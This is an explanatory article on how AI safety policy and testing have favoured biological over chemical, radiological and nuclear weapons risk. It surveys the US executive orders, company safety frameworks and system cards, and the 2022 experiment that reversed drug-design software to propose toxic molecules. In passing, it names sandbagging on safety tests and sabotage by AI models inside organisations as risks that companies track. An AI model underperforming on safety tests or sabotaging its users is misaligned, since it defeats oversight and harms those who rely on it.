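# Why AI-enabled chemical and nuclear risks drew less attention than biological risk

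## Four kinds of weapon under one label

Governments use the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) for weapons that kill by poison, disease, radiation or nuclear explosion. Since 2023 it has also been a heading in policy on artificial intelligence (AI), because officials and researchers worry that a capable AI model could help someone make or use such a weapon. Policy documents usually name the four together, but most of the safety tests that developers and researchers publish concern biological weapons. A smaller number concern chemical weapons, and few concern radiological or nuclear ones.

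Even within single documents, biological risk gets more attention than the other kinds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence prepared with help from more than 100 experts, has a section on "Biological and chemical risks" and none on radiological or nuclear weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a new AI model, judges biological risk on four kinds of evidence: what the model knows, what it can do as an agent, how it handles requests it should refuse, and whether it helps human participants in a study. For chemical weapons, it reports accuracy on a public set of questions and cautions that a high score would not show that the model could help anyone build a weapon. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's safety policy to one model, puts chemical and biological tests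 under a joint heading but describes the focus as risks from biological agents.

Several things could explain why biological risk drew more attention. A pandemic might do more harm than any chemical attack. Extra work on biology might also achieve more, because AI makes more difference there or because researchers can test for that difference. Or specialists in biological security may have organised before AI companies sought advice.

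### What the four words cover

*Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, defines a chemical weapon as "a chemical used intentionally to kill or harm with its toxic properties". It injures the people it reaches, but they do not pass it on as they would an infection. Many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, so scarcity is less of an obstacle than government controls on sales and the skill and equipment needed to turn the ingredients into a weapon. Of the four kinds, chemical weapons have the longest record of use in modern war. Armies used gas during much of the First World War, Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and the Syrian government used them in that country's civil war. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo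 released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins that organisms produce, to cause disease or death. Some pathogens pass from person to person, so an attack with one could keep growing long after the attacker had finished. Other agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, sicken the people exposed and spread little or no further. *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction* (2025), written by bioterrorism researchers for The Decoder, draws the same line. It says that toxins may kill small groups but cannot cause a pandemic, and that the field worries mainly about agents that can. Making biological weapons requires no rare mineral, although governments restrict access to the most dangerous pathogens. Japan's army used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and letters containing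 anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Nobody is publicly known to have started a pandemic on purpose.

Radiological weapons, such as the "dirty bomb", scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Contamination can drift or stick to clothing, but it does not multiply. The material is hard to get in quantity, although hospitals and industry use radioactive sources every day. In 1985 the United Nations disarmament yearbook recorded no known radiological weapons, and no attacker has set off a dirty bomb since.

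A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atoms, and it kills through blast, heat and radiation. One bomb can destroy a city. Fallout travels with the wind but fades with time and distance. Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which very few organisations outside governments could produce. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, but none has been used in war since the United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945.

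These categories overlap slightly, mainly over toxins. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) places toxins of biological origin under biology, as the biological weapons treaty does, but the chemical weapons treaty also covers toxins. Two laboratories could therefore run the same test, and one could classify it as biological and the other as chemical.

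States have dealt with each weapon separately, and the results differ a good deal.

| Weapon | Main treaty and year it took effect | Body that checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| Biological | Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | None; a small support unit in Geneva serves the members' meetings |
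| Radiological | No dedicated treaty | None; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises states on securing radioactive sources |
| Nuclear | Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, 1970 | IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear material in states without the weapons |

The chemical treaty is the strongest of these on paper and arguably in practice. Its members declare their stocks and factories, OPCW inspectors visit them, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last stockpile that any member had declared. The nuclear treaty lets five states keep their weapons while the other members accept inspection. The biological treaty bans biological weapons outright but has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on an inspection protocol, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The General Assembly first asked for controls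 on radiological weapons in 1969, at Malta's initiative, but no dedicated treaty followed.

### Where the label came from

The label comes from military and civil defence. In the 1940s and 1950s English-speaking forces used ABC for atomic, biological and chemical. NBC replaced it from the 1960s, with "nuclear" for "atomic". The R, for radiological, was added in the 1990s, when planners began to worry about dirty bombs, and some agencies later added an E for explosives. All these abbreviations served people who had to survive an attack or clean up after one. The grouping suits them because a filtered shelter, a sealed suit and a decontamination team are useful against several of the hazards, and the first crew on the scene may not know which one it faces. It doesn't depend on how hard a weapon is to make or how many people it could kill.

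Arms-control specialists saw the problem with such groupings long before AI became a concern. The older umbrella phrase is "weapons of mass destruction", and in 1948 a United Nations commission listed the kinds it covered. *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon*, a history of the phrase by someone who worked on arms control at the Pentagon in the early 1990s, recounts that the office tried to discourage its use because nuclear weapons were orders of magnitude more destructive than chemical or biological ones.

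AI researchers mostly adopted the CBRN label unchanged. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of possible disasters from AI, gives CBRN a single risk profile, in which a malicious person uses a capable model to attack more efficiently. This fairly describes misuse in general, but it leaves out whether the harm spreads by itself and whether the attacker must first obtain a rare material. Deciding which weapon to test for first requires knowing both.

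### How it entered AI policy

Concern about AI and weapons predates chatbots. In 2022 a group of drug-discovery researchers showed that their software could propose toxic molecules. They synthesised none of them, as Rosenzweig (2022) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*. The label "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) entered American AI policy at the presidential level on 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order introduced a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model", for large general models that could pose a serious risk to security. Its first example of such a risk was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use any of these four kinds of weapon.

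Later sections of the order covered fewer of the four kinds of weapon. The order directed the Department of Energy to build tools that could detect nuclear, nonproliferation, biological and chemical threats in a model's output, but did not name radiological ones. It required companies to report the results of "red-teaming", tests in which people deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a system. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, the reports had to cover a short list of dangers that included biological weapons but not the other three kinds. The threshold for reporting a model was also a thousand times lower if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10^23 computing operations used in training, compared with 10^26 for general models.

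The title of Section 4.4 refers to CBRN threats as a whole, but the section's opening sentence adds "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The section assigns the Department of Homeland Security a report on all four kinds of threat and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine a study of biosecurity alone. The rest of the section sets up screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, with no matching measure for suppliers of chemicals or radioactive sources.

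The lower computing threshold may only reflect that models of DNA and proteins need much less computing power than chatbots do. The drafters may have focused on DNA synthesis because firms in that industry largely screened their customers voluntarily, whereas chemical manufacturers already worked under treaty declarations and export controls. Still, a company or agency deciding in late 2023 which weapon to work on first could have read the text as giving priority to biological weapons.

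The Department of Homeland Security produced its report in 2024, and academic work such as *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) cites it. President Donald Trump's administration rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. A successor from June 2026, Executive Order 14409, revives some similar tasks, and its provisions on the most advanced models concern cybersecurity. The 2023 order's vocabulary is still in use. In a note on the 2026 order, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports calls for Congress to write standards for advanced AI in areas that include CBRNE, which adds explosives to CBRN.

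### How companies test for the danger

Much of the testing in the United States now depends on companies' promises because no binding federal rule requires it. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. In these frameworks, a capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards, and a capability evaluation tests whether a model has reached that level.

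One developer's framework, reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its biological threshold at a model that could enable "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. One of the evaluations for this threshold compares the model's answers about biological weapons with those of experts. If the model reached the threshold, the developer would have to strengthen its protections. The link between test and threshold is weak because the threshold describes a person and what that person could do, while the test yields a score, and the framework doesn't state the score at which the company must act. The framework scored 10 per cent in the review on whether its thresholds were quantitative.

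Such a threshold is meant to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available tools. Suppose experts give 4 out of 10 to plans written by novices with a search engine. If similar novices with an AI model score 4.2, the uplift is small, however much the model knows. If they score 7, it is large. A question-and-answer benchmark can't distinguish these cases because it has no comparison group working without the model.

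Measuring uplift properly takes many participants and expert markers, and early controlled trials, according to Gupta and colleagues, focused on biology. Their own study is a rare exception that covered all four domains. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, recruited people with little relevant training and compared those who had only public tools with those who also had a model. Specialists marked the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model sometimes gave expert-quality instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

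That result is weak evidence against the assumption that the danger must lie in biology. It comes from one controlled study of a model before release, and the participants only produced plans on paper. Turning a better plan into a working weapon would take further steps. But the study does show that researchers can run the same kind of trial on a neglected domain and learn something from it.

### What counts as attention

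Several kinds of public evidence show how much attention a risk receives. The most direct is the tests that developers run, many of which appear in system cards, the reports they publish with each new model. The thresholds in developers' frameworks are also evidence, because a company that sets no threshold for a weapon has promised nothing about it. Staffing and spending show which risks an organisation will pay to understand, but companies seldom publish a breakdown. Published research is the easiest evidence to count and perhaps the easiest to misread, because a hundred papers that reuse one benchmark add less than a single good trial.

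These traces can also conflict. A company may set a chemical threshold and then rely on a biological test to judge whether a model has crossed it. In February 2024, four months after Biden's order, Chaudhry and Klein's first recommendation to American policymakers was explicit testing for chemical weapons, which suggests they did not expect it to happen under a general heading.

Work on AI and nuclear risk is harder to count. Governments keep much of what they know about weapon design secret, and the 2023 order assigned the development of tests of AI models for nuclear risk to the Department of Energy, which does not have to publish its findings. If little has been published on AI and nuclear weapons, that may be because few people have studied the subject or because those who did could not publish.

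## How unequal the attention has been

Secrecy hides much of the work on AI and nuclear weapons, so any comparison of the four kinds of weapon has to rely on what companies and governments publish. How unequal the attention looks depends a good deal on which documents one compares. Recent laws, and the documents companies write to comply with them, name all four kinds. The companies' own lists of dangers to track are narrower, and two leading developers have removed nuclear and radiological weapons from theirs since April 2025. Attention is most unequal in testing, where biology accounts for nearly everything that developers report.

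### What companies undertake to track

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, issued in December 2023, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats in a single tracked category, alongside categories for cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in every category and committed not to release one that still rated high after safeguards. On paper, dangerous help with nuclear weapons alone could therefore have blocked a model's release.

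The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, divided that category. It kept biological and chemical weapons together on the tracked list and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of "research categories", alongside concerns such as sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a safety test than it could.

Moving nuclear and radiological risk from a tracked category to a research category changed what OpenAI had promised. In each tracked category, OpenAI measures every major release against two thresholds, High and Critical, and it won't release a model that reaches High until safeguards are in place. For a research category, it promises to study how the harm could happen, develop ways to measure it, and publish summaries where feasible. Nuclear and radiological risk has no High or Critical threshold, and OpenAI says it would respond to a worrying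 finding by strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it passes five tests: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, not already possible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The framework doesn't state which of these tests nuclear weapons failed. OpenAI gives two general reasons for putting a capability on the research list: the area needs more study before anyone can measure it rigorously, or the capability causes no direct harm but could weaken other safeguards. Only the first reason fits nuclear weapons, so the demotion looks like a judgement about measurement and is weak evidence that OpenAI thought the harm was small.

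Chemical weapons stayed on OpenAI's tracked list but received less attention than biological weapons. In a footnote, OpenAI commits to building safeguards against both chemical and biological threats but prioritizes biological evaluations, citing the greater potential severity of biological attacks. It then uses the biological results as a proxy for the whole category. The Critical threshold also emphasizes biology. A model can reach it by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, for which OpenAI's example is a biological agent, or by carrying out the full process of making a biological threat without human help, a route that has no chemical equivalent.

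This kind of proxy works if any model able to help with chemical weapons would also score high on biological tests. The two kinds of work do overlap, since both involve reading technical literature and finding out why a laboratory procedure failed. But the footnote gives no evidence that scores in one domain predict scores in the other, and the trial by Gupta and colleagues, which confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain, gives some reason for doubt. If uplift can differ that much between domains for the same model, a model could score low on biological tests and still help with chemical weapons.

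Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept the four-part CBRN label for longer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until early 2026, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) still applied this definition.

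Later the same month Anthropic dropped two of the four letters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under a rewritten version of the policy, covers four categories of catastrophic risk:

- production of known chemical or biological weapons
- production of novel chemical or biological weapons
- sabotage by AI models inside organisations that rely on them
- automated research and development

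In a footnote, Anthropic says that "for the time being" it is writing "CB" instead of "CBRN", because access to materials limits nuclear and radiological attackers more than knowledge does. It adds that it is still working with the Department of Energy on nuclear risk. The narrower scope still applied in May, when Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 4.8 and listed the areas it had evaluated under the policy as chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misalignment.

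Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, defines the two new thresholds that came with the rewritten policy. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" and to use them. A model has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare human experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of this kind. Anthropic's test for CB-2 is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

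The phrase about catastrophic damage is new, and it matters more for chemistry than for biology. The old ASL-3 definition covered help with a CBRN weapon of any size. In the Risk Report, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and declines to adopt the numerical definitions found in some laws. A chemical weapon that could kill dozens of people would have counted under the old wording but might not under the new wording. The threshold still includes chemical weapons, but probably fewer chemical attacks could trigger it.

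Not all the other companies moved in this direction. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, widened the scope of its framework. The first version, in May 2024, had thresholds for "biosecurity", and the second, in February 2025, replaced them with one for CBRN. Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the same month with thresholds for all four kinds of weapon. Meta's framework covered chemical and biological weapons, and the one from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, covered only biological threats. The table shows which weapons had a threshold in these seven frameworks at the end of April 2025, whether separately or as part of a joint category.

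| Company | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, until February 2026 |
| G42 | Yes | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No; research category |

All seven companies had a biological threshold, six had a chemical one and four had one for radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's change reduced the four to three. These are only seven of the better-known frameworks, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and collects company frameworks, describes a similar pattern. It treats biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the dangers the frameworks have in common.

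Counting thresholds makes attention look more even than it is. A company can add chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to its framework by replacing "biosecurity" with "CBRN", and the change requires no further work until someone has to build a test.

### What the law asks for

OpenAI's second policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), again names all four kinds of weapon. Its CBRN entry covers attacks and accidents with each, from design through to use. CBRN is one of four systemic risks the framework lists, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework exists to meet legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act.

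The legal document also sets a much lower bar for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under the legal document, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. Chemical attacks rarely kill thousands, but it is easy to imagine one killing more than 50 people. A chemical risk could therefore fall within the company's legal duties but below the level its own framework is designed to address.

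OpenAI's definition of CBRN names four types of weapon, but none of the three tiers it uses to grade CBRN capability mentions radiological or nuclear weapons. Tier 2 describes a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating "known biological or chemical threats", a phrase taken from the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Tier 3 follows the Critical threshold, including the route that applies only to biology. OpenAI says that it gives priority to biological evaluations and that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It promises further research on nuclear and radiological threats and continued talks with national security officials.

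Anthropic also keeps the two kinds of commitment separate. It explains in the Sonnet 5 system card that it has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and it notes in the Risk Report that the report covers its highest priorities and does not try to satisfy every regulation. At both companies, then, legislators and officials, who adopted the familiar four-part label, set the scope of the legal document, while the companies decide which weapons their researchers work on most.

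### What the tests contain

System cards show where the effort went, because developers have to list the evaluations they ran. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) has a chapter headed "CBRN evaluations" that presents results from ten evaluations, all of them biological. They include a trial with human participants, interviews of the model by biodefence specialists, multiple-choice questions on virology, and tasks in which the model worked through a long procedure with software tools. The results take up about twelve pages.

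Chemical risk gets two sentences in the same chapter. Anthropic says that it runs no internal chemical evaluations because it prioritizes biology, and that it draws on analysis by the British and American government institutes. It runs no internal nuclear or radiological evaluations either. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, tests the models for those risks under a partnership that began in February 2024, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results. The published count is therefore ten biological evaluations and no chemical, nuclear or radiological ones. Including the government work would make the count less lopsided, but by an unknown amount.

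One of the ten tests directly affected a model's release. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The average score was 25 per cent for the internet-only group, 42 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent with Claude Opus 4. Every participant still made errors that would have caused the plan to fail. Anthropic had decided beforehand that the risk was acceptable if a model multiplied scores by 2.8 or less. Opus 4 multiplied them by about 2.5, close enough that the company could not rule out the danger, so it released the model under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

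The groups were small, so the figures are rough, and a written plan is far from being a weapon. The threshold covered CBRN weapons as a whole, so a model reaches it by giving enough help with any one of the four kinds. Biological tests alone can therefore show that a model may have crossed the threshold, as they did for Opus 4, but not that it has stayed below it, because it might still be dangerous in one of the other three domains. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 safeguards after finding it below the level of concern for biological weapons. For the other three kinds, the company relied on partners whose findings the card doesn't report.

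Over the following nine months Anthropic revised its biological tests considerably but left its approach to chemistry unchanged. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an August 2025 addendum to the May card, again listed only biological results under the CBRN heading. The Opus 4.6 card of February 2026 has ten biological evaluations, as the May card did, but several are new and harder. Anthropic had retired tests on which its models scored too high for the results to mean much. In one new test, twenty molecular biologists with doctorates spent up to 20 hours over three days on a creative research problem, some with the model and some without. Those who used the model performed about twice as well, although the expert markers judged no plan both highly creative and likely to succeed. Another trial measured how much the model helped with a specialised virology protocol, and the American institute probed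 the model's biological skills separately. Anthropic repeated that it ran no internal chemical evaluations and gave priority to biology.

The effort therefore accumulated in biology. A team that has replaced tests that became too easy knows something about how quickly models improve in that field and which tests mislead. Anthropic had no comparable record in chemistry in February 2026 because it had never run a first round of tests there.

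The Risk Report of the same month shows how each stage of Anthropic's protections covered the four kinds of weapon. The company's usage policy forbids customers to use Claude for any CBRN weapon. Its training teaches the models to refuse harmful requests, including those about chemical and biological weapons. When the company pays outside hackers to break its safeguards, the eight harmful questions they try to get answered are all biological. The report's table summarising evidence on "chemical and biological weapons capabilities" has five rows, each describing a biological evaluation or a general test of laboratory biology. Protection against chemical misuse exists, but Anthropic had much less evidence on how well it works.

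Chemistry began to appear in the tests in spring 2026. In April Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, with a section on "chemical risk evaluations and mitigations". The Opus 4.6 card had titled its section simply "On chemical risks". According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the newer card's safety evaluations, two experts questioned the model on chemical weapons and reached conclusions similar to those of the biologists. The Mythos Preview card still has five sections of biological results, two of them on trials with human participants.

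The addition did not become routine. For Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, Anthropic reported five automated evaluations, three relevant to known weapons and two to novel ones, all biological. It said it had done no dedicated chemical weapons red teaming, though it kept monitoring for chemical misuse and blocking some of the most clearly dangerous chemical content. It did no expert biological red teaming either, because the model was weaker than others it had already examined. But Anthropic has no automated chemical weapons test, so cutting back to automated tests left only biological evaluations. The same card includes an organic chemistry test, but as a benchmark of the model's usefulness to scientists.

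Chemical evidence matters more as the judgements become closer. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added in the model's card that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers who were already well resourced. Anthropic reached the same judgement, CB-1 without CB-2, for Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Each of these judgements covers chemical and biological weapons together.

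Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but they were less happy with how Anthropic had reached that view. The decision rested mostly on the opinions of specialists who had worked with the model, possibly fewer than ten, and only three had given feedback on how far it could help with chemical weapons. The automated tests could not make up for so few specialists, because those designed for CB-2 were also biological. The reviewers also noted that Anthropic had let outside organisations assess a nearly final version of the model for other dangers, such as the risks of it acting autonomously, but had disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons.

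Three experts are better than none, the number used for internal chemical testing at the start of the year, but they are too few to show how much expert opinion varies. If one of three chemists thinks a model's help is serious and two disagree, the company learns little about what thirty would have said. This is a particular problem for a threshold defined by whether a model can replace a handful of world-leading specialists, because applying it depends on the judgement of people who know what those specialists do.

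### Government testers and public question sets

Government institutes test chemistry more regularly than companies do, although they often group it with biology. The UK's AI Security Institute has published results on expert-written questions in chemistry and biology since 2024. Anthropic's May 2025 system card shows that the company used the institute's chemical work in place of its own. So some of the gap in company tests exists because governments cover what companies leave out. Readers outside the institutes cannot easily check how well this arrangement works, because the companies publish their own biological results but no chemical results from their government partners.

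American official priorities have narrowed much as company categories have. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce of federal agencies to test models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Department of Energy still tests models for nuclear risks, but the centre is the government body that deals most openly with AI companies, and it now has little reason to publish on the subject. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two exercises by the centre, one on biology and one on cybersecurity.

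The best-known public question set is similarly uneven. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), whose initials stand for "weapons of mass destruction proxy", contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions meant to measure knowledge that might help someone cause mass harm. Biology has 1,273 questions, about three times as many as chemistry, which has 408. The other 1,987 concern cybersecurity, and none concern radiological or nuclear weapons.

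The three-to-one ratio matters less than it seems, because a score on 408 questions has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, which is good enough to compare most models. The larger difference is in the testing that follows. In biology, developers can go on to laboratory tasks, expert interviews and trials with human participants, as Anthropic did. They can also compare results with one another. Anthropic, for example, took its virology questions from a test that the major laboratories share through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In chemistry, testing often ends with the multiple-choice score, as it did for the Beam model.

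The WMDP benchmark does not measure knowledge of radiological or nuclear weapons. A small company without a government partner could use it to report at least a crude measure of its model's biological and chemical knowledge. To assess nuclear risk, the company would have to write its own questions in a field where the most relevant knowledge is classified, or ask a government to test the model.

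## The 2022 chemical demonstration and what followed

Chemistry comes a distant second to biology in published testing, but it supplied one of the best-known demonstrations that AI could help design a weapon. In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They described how drug-design software, set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, had proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours and rated them as highly toxic. The team briefed the White House that month. In February 2026, Anthropic still ran no chemical evaluations of its own. The experiment led to so little chemical testing in good part because of what it did and did not establish.

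### An overnight experiment

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how new research in chemistry and biology might create threats. For the 2021 meeting it asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, with little more than a dozen employees, for a talk on the misuse of AI in drug discovery. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* dates the invitation to 2020, but the experiment came later. *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024), a set of slides by the company's chief executive for an American government seminar, reproduces an email he sent to Urbina, a scientist on his staff, on 27 August 2021. Ekins still needed examples of misuse at that point, and the conference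 began on 12 September. The study therefore started as an illustration for a talk, and the two men had about two weeks to produce it.

The company normally looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. One part of its software proposes molecules, and another estimates their properties from data on known compounds and combines the estimates into a score. The software then proposes more molecules like the high scorers. Normally the score rises if a molecule seems likely to act on the disease and falls if it seems likely to poison the patient. Ekins and Urbina reversed the second rule, so that likely toxicity raised the score. Urbina told Chemistry World that they saw this possibility within five minutes of starting their discussion. He left the program running overnight on an ordinary desktop computer.

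By morning the software had produced the 40,000 molecules. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Many others were unfamiliar, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than any publicly known agent. The known agents were absent from the training data, but according to Scientific American, the team had asked for substances similar to one particular nerve agent, without giving the software its exact structure. Rosenzweig's conclusion from that absence, that the developers had "started from scratch", therefore goes too far. Finding that agent and its relatives shows that the search worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the software could discover an unfamiliar kind of poison.

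The company had more reason than most to foresee the danger. According to his slides, Ekins chose a nerve agent because he already had a project, funded by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, on modelling how the body processes pesticides and nerve agents. Yet he and his co-authors, who called themselves naive, wrote that neither this sort of work nor their research on Ebola had alarmed them, in a passage that Hendrix (2022) quotes in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*. If a firm that modelled nerve agents for the Pentagon had never considered misuse, firms further from the subject probably hadn't either.

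### Predicted poisons

Every toxicity figure in the study was a model's estimate, since nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. Ekins and Urbina stopped the computer work early because they wondered whether running the program had already crossed an ethical line, and they chose not to narrow the list to its most promising entries. Urbina accepted that the list contained false positives, but he thought there was a "real possibility" that it also contained something more potent than the nerve agent they had started from. He gave no estimate of how many predictions were right, and getting one would have required making toxic molecules.

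Many of the toxicity predictions are probably wrong. A search that keeps the highest-scoring molecules will also collect the ones whose toxicity the model most overestimates. The predictions are also least reliable at the extreme, since a molecule rated more toxic than every known agent falls outside the range of the model's training data. The figure of 40,000 measures how fast the software could generate candidates, and running it for another night would have increased the number without making anyone more able to cause harm.

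The finding that the system was easy to reverse holds up. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, the team showed that such a system takes little effort to redirect and then finds many candidates, but didn't show that any particular molecule was toxic. On this view the hazard lies in the redirection, so it doesn't depend on the predictions for the 40,000 molecules being accurate. This seems right, and it means that better prediction models would make the same reversal more worrying. But the ease of reversal matters only if the lack of a new molecule had been stopping people from making chemical weapons, and most of the critics thought it hadn't.

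### The critics' case

The fullest reply came from von Csefalvay (2022) in *A different shade of grey*, a blog post published that April. He agreed that the reversal was easy. He wrote that anyone in computational drug design already knew a program built to reduce toxicity could be made to increase it, and he called the paper an example of "trivial genius". But he thought the chance of an AI-designed chemical agent ever posing more than a theoretical threat was very low.

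He had several reasons. A model that infers effects from structure can't reliably judge whether anyone could make a molecule at reasonable cost, and drug companies have often had to drop effective compounds that they couldn't manufacture. A weapon also has to meet practical requirements that a toxicity score doesn't measure, and a less toxic substance may meet them better. Most important, known nerve agents are already lethal enough that an attacker gains almost nothing from a new one. Existing antidotes would also work about as well against new agents of the same type. He accepted that some kinds of novel agent would interest an attacker, but he argued that the models of the time didn't help find them. States had been able to do this sort of computational design for years and, as far as he could see, had got little from it.

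Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a column for *Science*, doubted that anyone "needs to deploy a new compound in order to wreak havoc", since using a known agent would be much easier. Lisa Jarvis, who quotes him in her Japan Times column *Confronting AI's potential to create new chemical weapons* (2022), added that AI had not yet proved good at inventing new drugs and so was unlikely, for the moment, to invent new weapons. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee, told Chemistry World that skilled chemists had long been designing new molecules, and that it wasn't clear what difference even more toxic ones would make.

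Rosenzweig had taken the opposite view. He conceded that making a molecule is harder than designing it, but said the pharmaceutical industry routinely goes from design to product, and he saw no reason why this should be less feasible for poisons. The cancer researcher Chris Bassil drew a different conclusion from the industry's experience in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. He argued that the problems with stability, raw materials and manufacturing that keep AI from producing miracle drugs would probably keep it from producing apocalyptic poisons too. The analogy isn't exact, since many drugs fail because of side effects that wouldn't matter to a poisoner. But the obstacles Bassil listed apply to both drugs and poisons, and they arise after the design stage, which the 2022 software had sped up.

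The critics also disliked the paper's proposed remedies, which were controlled access to models, a hotline for reporting people developing toxic molecules, and more ethical training in universities. Von Csefalvay wrote that this "solves a problem that the authors have failed to substantiate exists", and he feared that alarming headlines would bring rules that hampered medical research without stopping a determined state. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily lead to a weapon. In those programmes, she said, what looked possible in theory had repeatedly proved impossible in practice.

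Urbina and Ekins conceded some of this. They told Chemistry World that they saw the study as a first step in drawing attention to misuse, and Ekins stressed how valuable the tools were. They replied to the complaint that design is only one stage by saying that other AI tools might also help with making a molecule. That was a reasonable worry, but they hadn't tested it.

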